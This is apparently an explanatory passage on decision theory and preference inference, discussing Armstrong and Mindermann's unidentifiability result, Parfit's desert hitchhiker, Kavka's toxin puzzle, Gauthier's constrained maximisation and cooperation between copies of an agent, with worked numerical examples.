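All of these models fit seven answers out of ten, so the friend would have to ask other questions to tell them apart. The friend could ask what the teacher would do if a second new school, just like the first, made the same offer. In the logit model, the second offer is another chance to make a mistake, so the permanent post's share falls to 164 ÷ (164 + 70 + 70), or 54%. If the teacher is instead cautious in 70% of weeks, the second offer doesn't change her choice in those weeks, so she still takes the permanent post 70% of the time.

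| | Permanent post against one new school | Permanent post against two new schools | Post with the bonus against the same post without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function with random error | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| Utility functions with probabilities | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Utility functions without probabilities | Any share | Any share | 100% |
| Forecasting part and acting part | Depends on the acting part | Depends on the acting part | Depends on the acting part |

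The friend could also ask several questions on the same day. If the teacher has cautious and bold weeks, she should be more willing to insure her bicycle in the weeks when she wants the permanent post. Independent slips would not produce this pattern. To test the split between forecasting and acting, the friend could ask which post is better and, separately, which she thinks she will take. If her forecasts match her later choices much better than her rankings do, she can predict something about herself that her stated values leave out.

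The retest studies described earlier can't show by themselves whether people make slips or have different utilities on the two dates, because either would lower the correlation between the dates in the same way. Different measures of risk preference are only weakly related, which counts against one general switch between caution and boldness, because such a switch would move all the measures taken on one day together.

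### Why perfect prediction leaves values open

A predictor who only wants to be right doesn't have to choose between these models, but someone who wants to know the teacher's values does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation won't help. Even an observer who could already predict everything a person would do in any situation could not rule out any values she might have.

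Their proof divides a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. If π is her behaviour, a pair fits her when p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. Here are some pairs for a teacher who always chooses the permanent post:

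| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Security | Sensibly |
| The opposite of security | By always doing what serves her wants worst |
| Exactly the acts she performs, whatever they are | Perfectly, one act at a time |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of acts |

Most of these pairs are absurd, but a scientist's usual preference for the simplest explanation doesn't rule all of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Every pair that fits generates the teacher's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a program for the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines to that program produces the pair in which she wants nothing, or the one in which she wants whatever she does, so these absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. The pair in which she hates security and always defeats her own wishes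 is also about as simple as the sensible one, because it differs only by two added minus signs.

The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this difference in complexity as a conjecture. Their measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, though they argue that the result holds in any reasonable one.

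People often agree in their judgements of what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Davidson's interpreter uses one when she looks for the account that makes a person most reasonable. This assumption immediately rules out the account in which the teacher always defeats her own wishes.

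Tan and colleagues favour a more specific assumption, that people make fairly good use of limited time and memory. This assumption also makes the self-defeating teacher unlikely, because she would have to work out what was best for her and then waste the effort. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt related proposals that explain biases as efficient in the environments where people evolved. They think such explanations are extremely difficult to work out in practice and wrongly assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

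We could instead ask the teacher what she wants. Treating her reply as evidence about her values, and not just as more behaviour to explain, is also an assumption, but a reasonable one given how well people reported their own weights in the experiment on homes. However, Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their values change with details as small as the order of the questions. Any assumption will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how wrong it can be before we infer the wrong values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model of choice before this happens. These methods all look for a single reward function, though. If the teacher has a cautious one and a bold one, a method could get her biases exactly right and still infer a compromise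 between the two that she never holds.

### A promise in the desert

Unsettled values can seriously harm a person when she needs someone to trust her. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only passing driver a large reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. But he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying would only make him poorer, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him there for the night. Parfit can't solve this by deciding to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do.

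*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a version in which the traveller will die without help, the price is $1,000 and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both keep the money once they reached the city. They know this, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them to die. A functional decision theorist pays, because she treats her choice in the city as also determining what the driver predicted in the desert.

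A traveller who now intends to pay but may feel differently in the city would pass a lie detector, but a driver who forecasts behaviour might still refuse to take her. Suppose the rescue costs the driver $700 in time and fuel, and that she cares only about money. She will stop for anyone she thinks is at least 70% likely to pay the $1,000. If a traveller sincerely promises to pay, but the driver correctly puts the chance at 60%, the expected payment is $600. The driver therefore leaves her behind, although the traveller would probably have paid.

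What could save this traveller depends on why she is unreliable. If she has one utility function and makes random mistakes, then under the logit formula β times the advantage of paying is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. To reach 70% she needs ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the advantage of paying has to roughly double. But she may instead have a 60% chance of arriving as someone who keeps her word and a 40% chance of arriving as someone who cares only about money. Strengthening her sense of honour would then achieve nothing if it affected only the self who was going to pay anyway. She would do better to hand the driver a watch worth more than $1,000 and buy it back in the city. She could also promise $1,200, which would raise the expected payment to $720, as long as the higher price didn't make her less likely to pay.

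Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people who can make resolutions they cannot reconsider. Even a causal decision theorist would resolve to take one box before Newcomb's predictor examined her, but she would not resolve to give up smoking in Fisher's example, since no resolution can change her genes. In the desert, an irrevocable resolution would take the place of the settled values the traveller lacks. It would also bind her to pay if she later had a good reason not to, such as discovering that the driver had stolen her luggage.

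### People who are partly transparent

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to base morality on cases like this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared "straightforward maximisers", who always do what is best for themselves, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with one another even when they could gain by cheating. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their character better than chance but not perfectly.

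How well they can judge it determines which character pays. Suppose two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0. Half the population is constrained. Two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a constrained person mistakes a cheat for one of her own kind with probability q. In all other cases, neither cooperates. The expected payoffs are:

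Constrained: 1 + p/2 − q/2

Straightforward: 1 + q

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained people do better, 1.3 to 1.2. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, they do worse, 1.2 to 1.3. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, accepts that straightforward maximisation could become the right policy if people became much harder to read. A person who is trustworthy only in some weeks is harder to read than one who always is, so she may lose the benefits of cooperation even in her trustworthy weeks. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that Gauthier's argument may work only for one person joining a population that follows fixed rules, not for a population in which everyone chooses rationally.

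MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what it means to be disposed to cooperate. The disposition might be a mechanism, like a strong habit, that makes a person cooperate against her preferences at the time, but then it is hard to call her cooperation voluntary or rational. Or she might have acquired a new preference for cooperating with people like herself, strong enough to outweigh what she could gain by cheating. Cooperating is then what she most wants to do, which MacIntosh thinks makes better sense of Gauthier's argument, although the disposition no longer constrains her. On this reading, if the new preference fades before she reaches the cash machine, nothing in her values gives her a reason to keep her promise to pay.

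MacIntosh also asks why anyone should keep the disposition once it has served its purpose. Dean answers that it is perverse to call a policy wrong merely because the situation it was designed for has arrived. Parfit would agree that the traveller can rationally make herself trustworthy, but deny that this makes paying rational. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational.

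### Intending to do what one has no reason to do

The driver in the desert cares about what the traveller will do, but the billionaire in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) cares only about what a person intends. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner detects her intention, and she keeps the money whether she drinks or not. She may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

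She would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars, but by the time she has to drink, she will already have the money or have missed it. She can foresee that she will have no reason to drink, so it is very hard for her to intend to. Kavka concludes that reasons for action limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

An unreliable person would fare differently with the scanner and the driver. If she sincerely intends to drink but loses her resolve overnight, she has still earned the money, whereas the driver would have counted that risk against her. But if she knows how often her resolve fails, she may find it harder to form the intention, which is the difficulty Vavova's runner faced with her training.

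A less accurate scanner also changes the problem. Wapner (2024) replaces the scanner with a lie detector and reports estimates that current methods are right 70% to 80% of the time, for both truth-tellers and liars. A person who falsely says she intends to drink would have a 20% to 30% chance of getting the million without having to form that difficult intention.

### Twins and imperfect copies

A person might also face someone who reasons as she does. In the purest version, engineers copy a decision-making program built only to maximize its own money, put the copies in separate rooms and give them identical information. Each copy can send the other $10,000 of the engineers' money or take $1,000 for itself. Taking the $1,000 is better whatever the other copy does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But the copies are deterministic and will do the same thing, so each will get $10,000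 if both send and $1,000 if both take.

Evidential decision theory recommends sending, and so does functional decision theory, because the copies compute the same function. This is Newcomb's problem with a hidden prize of $10,000. As in that problem, the gap is the probability that the other copy sends given that this one sends, minus the probability that the other copy sends given that this one takes. Evidential decision theory favours sending whenever the gap is above 0.1, and for perfect copies the gap is 1.

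Small differences between two copies of an agent do not destroy the link between their choices. *Functional Decision Theory* compares such copies to two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, although either could malfunction. But copies whose values have diverged are more like calculators given different numbers, which may use the same method and get different answers.

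Suppose each copy has a 10% chance every year of changing its values so much that its choice no longer depends on anything it shares with the other. The probability that neither has changed after a year is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the gap shrinks at the same rate, it is about 0.12 after ten years and just under 0.10 after eleven. On the evidential rule, cooperation therefore stops being worthwhile in the eleventh year, even if neither copy has changed. It might stop earlier if a copy could examine its own values before choosing, because its choice would then be weaker evidence about the other's.

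A change in values need not break the link between two copies' decisions. The copies could come to want different things and still both reason that each should help the other if all copies who reason this way would benefit. To do so, they must decide in the same way and know enough about what the other wants to tell what would help.

### Cooperating with distant strangers

In a separate 2017 proposal, Oesterheld extends this reasoning to agents who are too far apart to communicate. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many beings who think about such problems much as we do. When one of them chooses to promote the others' values as well as its own, its choice is evidence that the others do too. On the evidential rule, all of them can then expect to gain. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to take part, because nothing she does can affect the others.

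The reasoning requires a surprising amount of knowledge about values. Suppose the teacher cares about education and a distant agent cares about wildlife. Each can work on its own cause, which produces 10 units of what it values, or on a joint project, which produces 4 units of what it values and 12 of what the other does. By choosing the joint project, the teacher loses 6 units, but if the gap between their choices is 0.7, she can expect to gain

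0.7 × 12 = 8.4 units

That is a good exchange if the distant agent knows what the teacher values. If it has only a 60% chance of guessing correctly, and its efforts are otherwise worthless to her, she can expect 0.6 × 8.4, or about 5 units, and should work on her own cause. The distant agent has to make the same calculation about her. It could never learn about her individually, so it would have to guess what beings in her position typically value. That should be easier than guessing one person's values, as it was for digital twins.

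Uncertainty about her own values can have the opposite effect. Suppose she is only 70% sure that education is what matters to her, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is really wildlife. Her own cause is now worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units to her and the joint project 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4, so cooperating costs her 0.6 units instead of 6. If the distant agent switches to the joint project, she expects to gain 12 units of education with a 70% chance that she values it, and to lose 6 units of wildlife with a 30% chance that she values that:

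0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.6 units

She should therefore cooperate if the gap is more than 0.6 ÷ 6.6, or about 0.09. The threshold was 0.5 when she was sure of her values. It is lower now because the joint project hedges against her being wrong about them.

This works only if there is something for her to be wrong about, and if a unit of education and a unit of wildlife are comparable. Suppose instead that she has two utility functions, one favouring education and one favouring wildlife, and no probabilities for them. Ignoring the distant agent, the joint project is 6 units worse than her own cause on the education function and 12 units better on the wildlife function. When the gap is 0.7, the distant agent's change of plan adds 8.4 units on the education function and subtracts 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on the wildlife function, so the joint project is ahead by 2.4 and 7.8 units respectively. She can then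 cooperate without settling what she values. If the gap were only 0.3, cooperation would lose 2.4 units on the education function and gain 10.2 on the wildlife function, and she would have no ranking of the two choices.
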